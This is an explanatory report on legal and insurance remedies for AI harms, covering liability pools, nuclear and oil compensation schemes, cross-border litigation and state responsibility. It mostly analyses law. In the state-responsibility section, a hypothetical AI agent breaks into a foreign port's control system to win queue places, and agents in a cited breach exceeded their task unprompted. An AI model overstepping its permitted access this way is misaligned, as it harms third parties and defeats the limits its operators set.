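The insurer also needs most claims to occur independently. Suppose it covers 10,000 clinics, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim each year (the figures are invented). It expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the clinics use unrelated systems, the insurer is very unlikely to receive more than 130 claims in a year, so $130 million will almost always be enough.

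If all the clinics use the same model, one bad update could injure a patient at every clinic. The insurer might then have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other year. Claims still cost an average of $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available at all times. If investors want 5 per cent a year for putting the other $9.9 billion at risk, that adds $495 million to the annual cost and raises each clinic's premium from about $10,000 to about $60,000.

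Insurers can encourage safety through their prices. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a discussion at RAND, an American research organisation, in which panellists suggested that insurers require documentation, testing and monitoring. This works best when insurers can tell which precautions reduce claims, but they have almost no claims to learn from when disasters are rare.

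### Exclusions and dedicated policies

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion, which excludes almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI from policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, among others. A clinic that renews its usual policy without reading the new wording may therefore have no cover for harm caused by its chatbot.

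Other insurers sell the missing cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that covers legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. That could help if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, but it might not help the patient who took ten times the right dose, because a model with a known error rate of one in 100,000 can hurt someone while performing as expected. A policy meant to protect victims should pay whenever the company is liable, even if the model met its target.

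The problem for large developers is finding enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that California uses as a threshold for catastrophic risk. The following month Yoshua Bengio called for governments to make AI companies buy insurance like that of nuclear operators.

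### How nuclear insurance works

American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s because one accident could bankrupt them and no insurer would cover the whole loss. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

The 1957 Act left the question of fault to state law, and Congress provided only in 1966 for operators to waive their main defences after a serious release of radiation. The government's guarantee added $500 million to the $60 million that private insurers offered, and the Act capped liability at $560 million. Tran is therefore not quite right that the Act imposed strict liability on operators and made the federal government the final guarantor of damage above the private insurance.

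From 1975 Congress replaced most of the government's layer with money from the industry. An operator of a large reactor now buys $500 million of insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, the operators of the country's roughly 95 reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. They pay most of this in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If damages exceed that total, Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public, but it has set no money aside.

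The first layer has worked. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly opened an office nearby and paid evacuated families' living expenses. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. No accident has yet required the second layer.

Many other countries belong to one of two international systems, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both channel liability to the operator, so victims can claim only from the operator, and neither requires them to prove fault. Under the revised Paris system, the operator covers at least €700 million, its government brings the total to €1.2 billion, and the member states together bring it to €1.5 billion. The revised Vienna system sets a minimum of 300 million special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or roughly $400 million. Each country can set a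 higher limit.

Nuclear operators are liable even for damage from a terrorist attack, since they are best placed to protect the plant. The Paris Convention does exempt them from paying for damage from armed conflict, although Tran suggests otherwise. Its 2004 revision kept that exemption but ended the one for natural disasters.

### Oil spills and vaccine injuries

Tanker owners must insure against oil spills and are liable even if they are not at fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. If that isn't enough, an international fund pays. Its money comes from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, so the cargo's buyers share the cost with the shipowner. The fund can also pay when nobody can identify the ship, if the claimant shows that the oil came from a tanker.

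A compensation fund with a limit on its total payout may have to pay everyone less than their full loss. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the international oil spill fund at first paid only 15 per cent of each approved claim because it expected claims to far exceed its limit. Governments then created a supplementary fund for countries that wanted more cover.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, COVAX supplied vaccines around the world and ran a no-fault compensation scheme for 92 lower-income economies. Claimants had to show that a vaccine had probably caused a serious injury, but not that anyone had been careless. Those who succeeded were offered a lump sum based partly on average income in their country, and gave up the right to sue over the injury if they accepted it.

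| Scheme | First layer | Later layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | $500 million of insurance per site | Up to about $166 million per reactor | About $16 billion |
| Revised Paris system | At least €700 million from the operator | The operator's government, then all members | €1.5 billion or more |
| Oil pollution funds | Shipowner's insurer, up to 89.8 million SDR | Main fund, then supplementary fund | 203 million SDR, or 750 million SDR (about $1 billion) with the supplementary fund |
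| COVAX | A levy of 10 cents per dose, with insurance behind it | None from the manufacturer | A set formula for each person |

### What does not transfer to AI

A nuclear plant has one licensed operator and a fixed location, and radiation can usually be traced to the plant. An AI accident may involve a model's developer, a firm that retrained it and a customer who gave it access to a database. Tran doubts that channelling all liability to one of these parties is practicable, especially if that party is a small company in a poorer country. Channelling liability to the frontier developer would avoid that difficulty, but a developer cannot control copies of an open model.

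Germany and Austria resisted the Paris Convention's rule during the drafting because they thought it unfair to put efficient compensation ahead of holding the careless party responsible. If only the developer had to pay, a clinic that removed its pharmacist check to save money would escape liability. An AI fund could solve this by paying the patient first and then recovering the money from the clinic.

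The number of contributors matters too. The operators of ninety-five reactors can share a large loss, but the few frontier AI developers would each owe much more for the same loss. Oil importers pay by the tonne, and the obvious equivalent for AI is a charge on compute. It would be easy to collect, but developers of efficient models would pay too little for the danger those models pose.

The COVAX scheme dealt with a few products and a medical question that doctors could review. A no-fault fund for AI harm would help a patient who took a wrong dose and whose chat record shows what happened. It could do much less for someone who says a chatbot worsened their depression, because the cause would still be in dispute.

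Tran's objection to state funding is stronger. Governments wanted people to take vaccines quickly because each vaccination also helped protect others, while companies release AI products mainly to make money. If taxpayers cover the losses, the companies keep the profits and have less reason to be careful. Tran finds more support for public money where the government is involved, for example because it helped develop the AI or deployed it. On that basis, the state should compensate people harmed by its own benefits software, but should not automatically insure every chatbot.

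### A worked example of an AI pool

In this example with invented figures, five developers each buy $1 billion of insurance and each promise $2 billion to a shared pool if any of them causes a loss above $1 billion. One developer then causes a $15 billion loss. Of the five insurance policies, only that developer's pays out, because the other four cover other companies.

$1 billion + (5 × $2 billion) = $11 billion

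$11 billion ÷ $15 billion = 73%

| Loss | Insurance | Pool | Unpaid | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | None | 100% |
| $15 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | 73% |
| $150 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $139 billion | 7% |

A business that lost $300,000 in the $15 billion accident would get $220,000 unless the state or the developer paid the rest. To cover the whole loss, each developer would have had to promise $2.8 billion.

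The 73 per cent figure also depends on every member paying. If the developer that caused the accident goes bankrupt before it contributes, the cover falls to $9 billion, or 60 per cent. If members pay in five yearly instalments (nuclear operators would have somewhat longer), only $3 billion is available in the first year. Members should therefore have to keep part of their contribution in cash or bank guarantees. The state could also lend the pool money so that victims don't have to wait, and collect the instalments itself. This would cost taxpayers much less than giving the pool the money.

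### Moral hazard, caps and public subsidy

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. In the example, the developer at fault contributes only $2 billion towards a $15 billion loss. Suppose a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the developer's annual chance of causing the accident from 2 to 1 per cent. It would prevent an expected $150 million of harm a year but save the developer only $20 million in expected pool contributions, so the developer has a financial reason not to take it.

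If the pool could recover the other members' $8 billion from a careless developer, the saving would rise to $100 million and the precaution would pay for itself. Members also have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up their own institute to inspect plants because they knew that one bad operator could damage the whole industry. AI developers compete more fiercely than nuclear operators and would not want rivals reading their training records, so independent inspectors should examine them and report to the pool.

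The scheme can cap what the insurer and each of the other members pay without capping what the developer at fault pays. This makes exposure predictable for insurers and investors, and the argument for a liability cap is that they need to know the most they could lose. If the developer that caused the accident has $50 billion, it is hard to see why it should keep $48 billion while victims go without $4 billion in compensation. Investors have financed frontier AI for years without a cap, although they refused to finance nuclear reactors without one.

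If a legislature still wants the cap, the state should charge developers for the protection. If a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the $15 billion accident, the state's promise to pay the missing $4 billion is worth $40 million a year. Without a fee of that size, taxpayers subsidise the developer even in years when nothing happens. Nobody knows the true chance, so officials would have to set the fee by judgement and revise it as they learned more. That uncertainty is a reason to limit the state's promise, because a fee based on a $15 billion accident would cover very little of a $150 billion one.

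### Who decides the claims

Existing schemes differ in who decides claims. After a nuclear accident in the United States, one federal court can hear all the claims and approve a plan for dividing limited money. The oil funds assess claims themselves, but a claimant who disagrees can sue in a national court. A private claims company ran the COVAX scheme, with medical reviewers and an appeal panel.

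Developers should not decide claims on a pool that they finance, because every refusal saves them money. An independent panel could decide the claims instead, with a majority of members who have no ties to the industry and technical experts to advise on causation. The panel would owe claimants due process, including a decision within a fixed time and a right of appeal to a court. Notice of the pool should go out through doctors, schools and the press, since injured people may have stopped using the product and would not see a notice there.

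The panel will have to pay people before it knows how many claims there will be. In the $15 billion example, it might pay half of each proven loss at once, or $7.5 billion, and hold back the other $3.5 billion for late claims. The revised Paris Convention allows 30 years for claims over injury or death because radiation can take that long to cause illness. Losses from a cyberattack usually appear within months, so a fund could set an earlier deadline for those claims and release the reserve to the victims sooner. People who accept a payment should keep the right to sue the developer for the rest of their losses, since the fund would cover only 73 per cent.

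## Pursuing a private claim across borders

AI companies have no compensation pool yet, so someone injured by a foreign company's model has to find a court that will hear the claim and a defendant who can pay.

Suppose the patient who took ten times the right dose of a heart drug lives in Southeast Asia instead of Germany, in the same country as the firm that made the chatbot. The firm built it on an American developer's open model. The patient has lost $40,000 in wages and hospital bills. The firm has little money and no insurance, while the developer has billions of dollars but no office in her country.

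| | Suing in her own country | Suing in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction (the court's power to decide) | Clear over the firm, doubtful over the developer | Clear over the developer, probably none over the firm |
| Applicable law | Probably her country's | Possibly her country's too |
| Evidence | The firm's records are nearby, the developer's are abroad | The reverse |
| Collecting the money | Hard unless the firm can pay | Easy if she wins |

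### Which court can hear the case

Courts in the patient's own country can hear her claim against the firm. They may also hear one against the developer, because many countries let people sue a foreign company that causes harm within their borders. In November 2026 Ontario's Court of Appeal let news publishers' copyright claim against OpenAI go ahead in the province, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The patient's argument is weaker than the publishers', because the developer only published a file that the firm downloaded.

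In the EU, the Brussels I Regulation lets people from any country sue a company where it is based. People can also sue an EU company where the harm happened, and consumers can sue at home if a business directs its sales there, even if the business is outside the EU. If the developer were French, the patient could sue in Paris. The judge could not decline the case just because a court in the patient's country would be more convenient, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled that out in *Owusu v Jackson* (2005). The judge could pause the case only in limited circumstances, such as when a court in the patient's country was already hearing it.

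American courts can hear any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014). In other states, the claim has to be connected with what the company did there. The Southeast Asian firm has probably done nothing relevant in California, so the patient can't bring both companies before one American judge.

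Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, an American judge who has jurisdiction can still dismiss a case if a foreign court is available and much better placed to hear it. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), relatives of people killed in a Scottish plane crash sued the American manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local claimant's, and that less generous law abroad is not normally a reason to keep the case.

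OpenAI is relying on this rule after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account and considered alerting the police, but did not. One injured girl's family sued in British Columbia in March. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that seven more families sued in the United States in April, and that thirty people who had been at the shooting did the same in September. *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs can recover more in California. The plaintiffs' lawyers told CFJC Today that the largest punitive award in Canadian history is $1.5 million, and that the estates of the murdered children cannot claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia.

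OpenAI replied that the victims, police, doctors and much of the evidence about causes are in Canada, where a California court cannot summon them (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). This is a serious argument, but OpenAI itself decided not to call the police. The patient would find it harder to keep her case in California, because a firm in her own country designed the chatbot and sold it to her clinic.

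A dismissal can still help the claimant, because American judges often make the company promise to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction. That removes one of the company's best objections to paying later.

### Which country's law applies

EU courts choose the law for most injury claims under the Rome II regulation. In product cases, they normally apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. If it wasn't, they apply the law of the country where she acquired the product or, failing that, the country where the injury happened, again only if the product was on sale there. A company that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the chosen country can insist on the law of its own country instead.

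If the patient sued a French developer in Paris, the judge would therefore probably apply her country's law. French procedure would decide how she obtained documents, but under Rome II, legal presumptions come from the law that governs the claim, so the new EU directive would not help her prove a defect.

American states have their own rules for deciding which law applies. California courts compare the interests of the places involved, and could apply her country's law to all or part of the claim, so suing in San Francisco may not increase a $40,000 claim to $1 million.

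### How to get evidence from abroad

An open model gives the patient an unusual advantage because her expert can download the same version and test it on drug doses without anyone's permission. The expert would also need the local firm's instructions to the model, details of any retraining it did, and the record of the patient's conversation. Her own court can order the firm to produce all three.

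The developer's internal tests and warnings are harder to get. A US statute, Section 1782, lets federal judges order a company in their district to provide evidence for a foreign court case. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court said such help is usually less necessary when the company is already a party to the foreign case, because the foreign court can order it to produce the evidence. The patient may therefore have a better chance of getting the developer's records if she sues only the firm, but then she could not win compensation from the developer in that case. Her court could also send a formal request under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention if her country has joined it, as Singapore and Vietnam have.

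American lawsuits can uncover a great deal of information. In December a federal judge refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

### Whether a judgment can reach the developer's assets

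Suppose a court in the patient's own country orders the developer to pay her $40,000. The developer has no property there, so she has to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention would be the obvious route because it requires courts in member countries to enforce one another's qualifying judgments without reconsidering who was right. Courts can refuse for a few reasons, such as fraud or lack of proper notice, and need not enforce punitive damages. But Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, a Dutch government list, shows the convention in force only for the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and no Southeast Asian country appears on the list.

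Membership alone might not help her. For physical injuries, a judgment qualifies if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the court's country. The developer trained and released its model in the United States. Her lawyers could argue that the direct cause was the chatbot's answer, which she received at home, but the developer would say that was the firm's act. The judgment could also qualify if the developer had accepted her court's jurisdiction. The convention excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and insolvency, as the law firm Stephens Scown points out.

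Without a treaty, a claimant who wins in her own country depends on the law of the American state where the developer has assets. California enforces foreign money judgments if the foreign court was impartial, gave the defendant notice and had jurisdiction. A developer that never appeared in that court and has no office in her country will dispute jurisdiction.

A large award can also be worthless if the trial was unfair, so the patient needs a fair, well-documented trial more than a large award. Texaco persuaded American judges to send a pollution case to Ecuador, where the courts ordered Chevron, which had since bought Texaco, to pay $9.5 billion. In 2014 a judge in New York found that the claimants' lawyers had won by fraud and barred them from enforcing the award in the United States.

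### What importers and representatives do for a claimant

The EU's AI Act avoids much of the difficulty of reaching a foreign provider by requiring providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Open models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative mainly keeps documents and answers officials' questions.

Under the new product liability directive, a German patient could sue a foreign manufacturer's importer or representative and enforce the judgment in any member state without a separate procedure. But neither law requires the representative to have insurance, so it may be a small office with little money.

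None of this helps the Southeast Asian patient, because the chatbot she used was not sold in the EU. Her own government could copy the idea and require foreign AI companies to name an insured local representative. That would work for companies that sell a service there, but a developer that only publishes a free model could ignore the rule.

### The Australian mayor's claim against OpenAI

ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, had gone to prison for bribery at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. He was the one who had reported the bribery. In April 2023 he said he might sue OpenAI if it didn't correct the claim. Reuters expected this to be the first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT's output (*Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content*, 2023).

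The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* gives Hood's account of what happened next. His lawyers struggled to work out whom to write to. OpenAI ignored their first letter, then pointed to a small disclaimer on its website. It later changed ChatGPT so that it no longer repeated the claim, which reduced the damages he could expect. A trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, so he dropped the case. Wilding (2024) adds that Hood would have struggled to prove that enough people had seen the false statement.

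Accounts of how Hood's case ended differ. Panichi (2024) reports in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* that Hood's lawyer confirmed a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. Neither account mentions a payment.

An Australian judgment might not have been enforceable in the United States, because a 2010 US law stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American standards for protecting speech. Suing in the United States would have been risky too. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a similar claim by Mark Walters, a radio host, partly because he had not shown that the journalist who saw ChatGPT's false statement believed it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025)).

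### Arbitration and distant courts

A company may also argue that the injured person agreed to bring any claim elsewhere. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, requires disputes to be heard in California courts, but it binds the firm that uses the model, not the firm's patients. It also requires the firm to cover Meta's losses if someone sues over the firm's use of the model. A small firm could therefore have to pay even when a patient successfully sued Meta.

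People who use a developer's own chatbot have usually accepted the developer's terms, which may require disputes to go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, and claimants don't have to travel if the hearing is held by video. But American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses against consumers, even clauses that ban group claims, and a group claim may be the only kind worth bringing over a small loss.

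Other courts are more protective. Uber's terms required David Heller, a driver for its food delivery service in Ontario, to take disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands and pay about US$14,500 in upfront fees, which was most of what he earned in a year. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court refused to enforce the clause. In the EU, a clause that sends a consumer to a distant court generally has no effect unless the consumer agreed to it after the dispute began.

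Arbitration would solve the patient's biggest problem if the developer agreed to it. More than 170 countries, including the United States and all the larger countries of Southeast Asia, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The developer could agree to a hearing in her country at its own expense, and she could then collect any award in California, but she can't force it to agree. The Tumbler Ridge families faced the same difficulty with mediation, which British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of abandoning (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

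### Complaints outside court

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN's Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should help repair harm that they cause or contribute to. Every business should also have a complaints procedure that meets eight tests. Chatham House, a British research institute, lists these tests in its work on AI and human rights.

| Test | What it could mean for the patient |
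|---|---|
| Legitimate | Someone outside the product team decides |
| Accessible | The form is free, in her language and open to former users |
| Predictable | She knows the steps and how long each will take |
| Equitable | She gets the chat record and independent advice |
| Transparent | The firm reports progress to her and results to the public |
| Compatible with rights | The remedy meets human rights standards |
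| A source of learning | The firm uses complaints to prevent more wrong doses |
| Based on dialogue | Patients help to design the procedure |

Because individual complaints do little about errors that affect many people, Chatham House also recommends allowing complaints against a whole system.

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published due diligence guidance for companies that develop or use AI. Under the guidance, a company that caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one, which may include money, medical care, an apology or withdrawal of the system. A company linked to the harm only through a business relationship should press its partner to act. The patient would argue that the developer contributed to the harm by releasing a model it had not tested on medical questions. The developer, which may never have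 heard of the firm, would reply that it was at most linked to the harm.

The guidance is voluntary, but she can complain about the developer to a National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Fifty-two countries have one, none of them in Southeast Asia, but the American office can consider what an American company does abroad. It decides whether to accept the complaint, offers mediation, and publishes a statement that may include recommendations. It can't order the developer to attend, hand over documents or pay.

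The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) shows how rarely individuals benefit. The offices had accepted 39 per cent of the individuals' complaints that closed in 2025, compared with 86 per cent of those from non-governmental organisations. Mediation took place in 40 per cent of all accepted cases, and a quarter of those mediations produced an agreement. If these mediation and agreement rates also held for individuals, about four in 100 of their complaints would end in a mediated agreement. Accepted cases took 29 months on average. Because the offices accept organisations' complaints more often, the patient should look for one willing to complain for her.

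One completed case concerned decisions by algorithm. In April 2021 an international alliance of drivers' unions complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber, partly over the way it blocked drivers' accounts. The two sides couldn't agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the contact point found that Uber's practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and ways to complain. It made recommendations, but the drivers received no compensation. The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €825 million over automated decisions to block accounts, according to mind's *Uber fined over 800 million euros for automated algorithmic decisions*. Unlike a contact point, a regulator can compel a company, but a fine doesn't compensate the drivers either.

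A case from Myanmar is closer to the patient's position. A Dutch research group complained on behalf of 474 local organisations about the Norwegian company Telenor, which was selling its Myanmar phone business. After more than four years, Norway's contact point said Telenor should actively help remedy the harm and recommended that it keep working on a scheme to support people at risk because of their digital records. The contact point could publish this finding even though Myanmar has no contact point of its own, but it could not make Telenor fund the scheme.

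### Who gets a remedy now

People in the EU who are injured by a product on sale there have the best prospects, at least once their country has adopted the new directive. Someone badly hurt elsewhere by an American developer's own service can find American lawyers who work for a share of the winnings, but the judge may end the American case before trial by sending it abroad. Hood's experience suggests that a person with a small claim can hope for a correction if the press takes an interest. The patient could probably recover her loss at home if the local firm were insured, but it isn't, so she will probably get little or nothing.

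A large part of the problem is that her claim is small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a case against the developer in California would cost $300,000 for experts and lawyers, however many patients joined it, and had a 30 per cent chance of success. Her $40,000 claim would be worth $12,000 on average, so no lawyer would take it alone. With 25 such patients the case would break even, and with 100 each would pay $3,000 to pursue a claim worth $12,000. But only the firm and its clinics know who else received a wrong dose, so she would need a court or a health regulator to make them contact the other patients.

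## Claims between states and international bodies

A government can sometimes take up a claim that its citizens cannot afford to bring. The patient's government could complain to the United States about the developer's model, but it would have to show that the United States itself had broken international law. Under the law of state responsibility, a state is rarely held to account for what a private company does, and private companies build and run most AI.

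### Which conduct counts as a state's own

The standard text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its text is not a treaty, but courts treat much of it as existing law. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

In a hypothetical case, a shipping firm in state A tells an AI agent to find its customers earlier places in the queue at the main port in state B. The agent breaks into the port's control system, and the cranes stop. On the first day, state B tells state A which servers the agent is using. State A's regulator has the power to order a shutdown but does not do so until the fifth day. The port reopens at the end of the sixth day, having lost $60 million a day.

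| Version of the case | Is the conduct state A's own? |
|---|---|
| The firm acts alone | No, though A may have failed in its own duty to stop it |
| A's navy instructs the firm to shut the port | Yes |
| A's customs office runs the agent, which goes beyond its orders | Probably, because a state answers for its offices even when they exceed their authority |
| A law lets the firm inspect cargo for the government, and it uses the agent to do so | Probably, because the firm is exercising government authority |
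| A learns of the shutdown and adopts it as a weapon in a trade dispute | Yes, to the extent that A adopts it |

Under the standard that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied in 1986, a government isn't responsible for what a developer's AI agents do just because it subsidises the developer and buys its models. The ICJ, which hears cases between states, held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and paid, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened.

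Agents also make it more common for work done on a state's behalf to exceed the state's instructions. If A's navy had hired the firm only to look for weaknesses in the port's software, A's responsibility for stopping the cranes would depend on whether that was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it. Human contractors seldom exceed their instructions so far by accident, but the agents in the Hugging Face breach went well beyond their task without anyone telling them to.

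### Trail Smelter and the duty to prevent harm

State A may still have broken a duty of its own. Transboundary harm is harm that people in one state suffer from activity in another. The best-known precedent concerns a Canadian company's lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its fumes drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

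UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), in the UN's collection of arbitration awards, records how the two governments settled the dispute. Under a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and a tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide the rest with help from two scientists. The members toured the valley and heard witnesses in three cities, then told the governments that the data were inadequate for a permanent decision. The governments gave them more than two extra years, which the scientists used to track the gas with balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders. Canada paid for this trial period.

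In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage from 1932 to 1937, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. In 1941 it held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It also ordered permanent controls on the smelter.

The precedent is well known but narrow. Canada had already accepted responsibility by treaty, and the tribunal found no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so it relied on rulings in disputes between American states. The ICJ has since confirmed the broader principle in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). It held Albania responsible for the deaths of 44 British sailors killed by mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

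The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take reasonable steps but need not guarantee the result. Which steps are reasonable depends on what the state knew, what it could do and how serious the danger was. State A is in a weak position because it knew which servers to switch off and had the power to do so. It would have a much better defence if the agent had finished its work before anyone noticed.

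Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them when the harm is done through computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed it only as a voluntary norm. France and Germany have since treated it as law. The United States and Britain have doubted that there is enough state practice to create a binding rule, and State A's lawyers would start with that objection.

The International Law Commission has written two other relevant texts, neither binding. Under its 2001 articles on prevention, states should authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the risk to other countries, and notify and consult those countries. The articles cover both very unlikely disasters and probable lesser harm, which suits frontier AI. But they apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences, which might include stopped cranes but probably not a frozen payment system.

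The commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss deal with accidents that happen even though the state took care. They recommend that the state where the activity takes place make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance, and find more money if that doesn't cover the loss. They also say foreign victims should have the same access to that state's courts as its own citizens. If state A had followed these principles, the port could claim against a solvent firm, and state B might not need to accuse anyone of breaking international law.

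### What state B could claim

State B must first give state A notice of its claim. If it claims on behalf of the port's private owner, the owner normally has to try state A's courts first, unless they offer no effective remedy. State B can ask for three forms of reparation: restoration of the earlier situation, money, and what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology.

State A's own breach caused only part of the loss. Suppose that an order on the first day would have reopened the port after two days, and that the port's failure to keep a manual backup caused a quarter of the remaining loss.

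(6 − 2) days × $60 million = $240 million

$240 million × 75% = $180 million

State A would owe $180 million of the $360 million total. The port would have to claim the first two days' loss from the firm.

No court can hear state B's case unless state A has agreed to its jurisdiction, either in a treaty or for this dispute. Without that agreement, state B can negotiate or take countermeasures, temporarily suspending an obligation it owes to state A, such as a promise to admit state A's goods on easy terms. The International Law Commission would require countermeasures to be proportionate and to respect human rights, and it rules out force. Before taking them, state B would normally have to demand reparation and offer to negotiate. A small country that depends on a large one for trade may lose more from countermeasures than it recovers.

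### The Cosmos 954 settlement

In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were lethal. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning and took months to answer its questions about the reactor.

Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground. When Canada claimed compensation for debris from a Soviet satellite, it therefore did not have to show that the Soviet Union had been careless. The Soviet Union had admitted the debris was its own, and one fragment carried Cyrillic letters. JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), which reproduces the documents, gives Canada's claim as C$6,041,174.70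 and the settlement as C$3 million.

That was just under half of the claim and about 21 per cent of the cost of the clean-up. Canada had claimed only the extra expense, leaving out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, add that Canada asked for no interest and that the two sides needed three negotiating sessions in 1980. The agreement contained no express admission of liability.

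Canada also argued that the satellite's entry had violated Canadian sovereignty, whether or not it did damage. Schwartz and Berlin think that argument was extremely weak. State B would face a similar problem if the agent had entered the port's network and left without touching anything, because governments also disagree about whether a harmless intrusion breaks international law.

### The UN Compensation Commission

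After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for the losses and set up a commission to value them. The commission received about 2.7 million claims totalling $352.5 billion. It accepted about 1.5 million of them and awarded $52.4 billion, 15 per cent of the sum claimed. Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, according to UN News' *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022).

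The commission could pay because it had a steady income that Iraq did not control. It took a share of Iraq's oil revenue, starting at 30 per cent and eventually falling to 3 per cent, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. The Security Council could impose this levy because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions.

Governments collected their citizens' claims and submitted them together. The commission sorted the claims by type and generally gave priority to individuals. People who had been forced to flee could get a fixed sum, usually $2,500 or $4,000, with very simple proof. Panels of three commissioners checked the smaller claims in bulk, using computer matching and sampling, and examined the large ones individually. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to Kuwait's state oil company, according to UN News' *UN panel pays out over $1 billion in reparations for Iraq's invasion*.

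Payments also went through governments, which might have kept the money. To guard against this, a government had to distribute each payment within a year or return it, according to UN News' *UN panel pays out nearly $1 billion for losses from Iraqi invasion* (2002).

The procedure was much less fair to Iraq, which could comment on summaries of the claims but saw the full files only in some large or unusual cases, and could not appeal. Bulk processing was the only practical way to pay more than a million people in their lifetimes, but limiting Iraq's role was harder to justify in a claim for billions of dollars than in one for $2,500.

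### The claims commission for Ukraine

The Ukrainian process began by collecting evidence in a register of damage, opened under the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. The register had received about 200,000 claims by November 2026, according to Anderson's *In the digital realm of the “RD4U”* (2026). It now accepts claims in all 43 planned categories, including the state's claims for environmental damage (President of Ukraine's *Register of Damage for Ukraine Opened All 43 Claim Categories for Compensation* (2026)).

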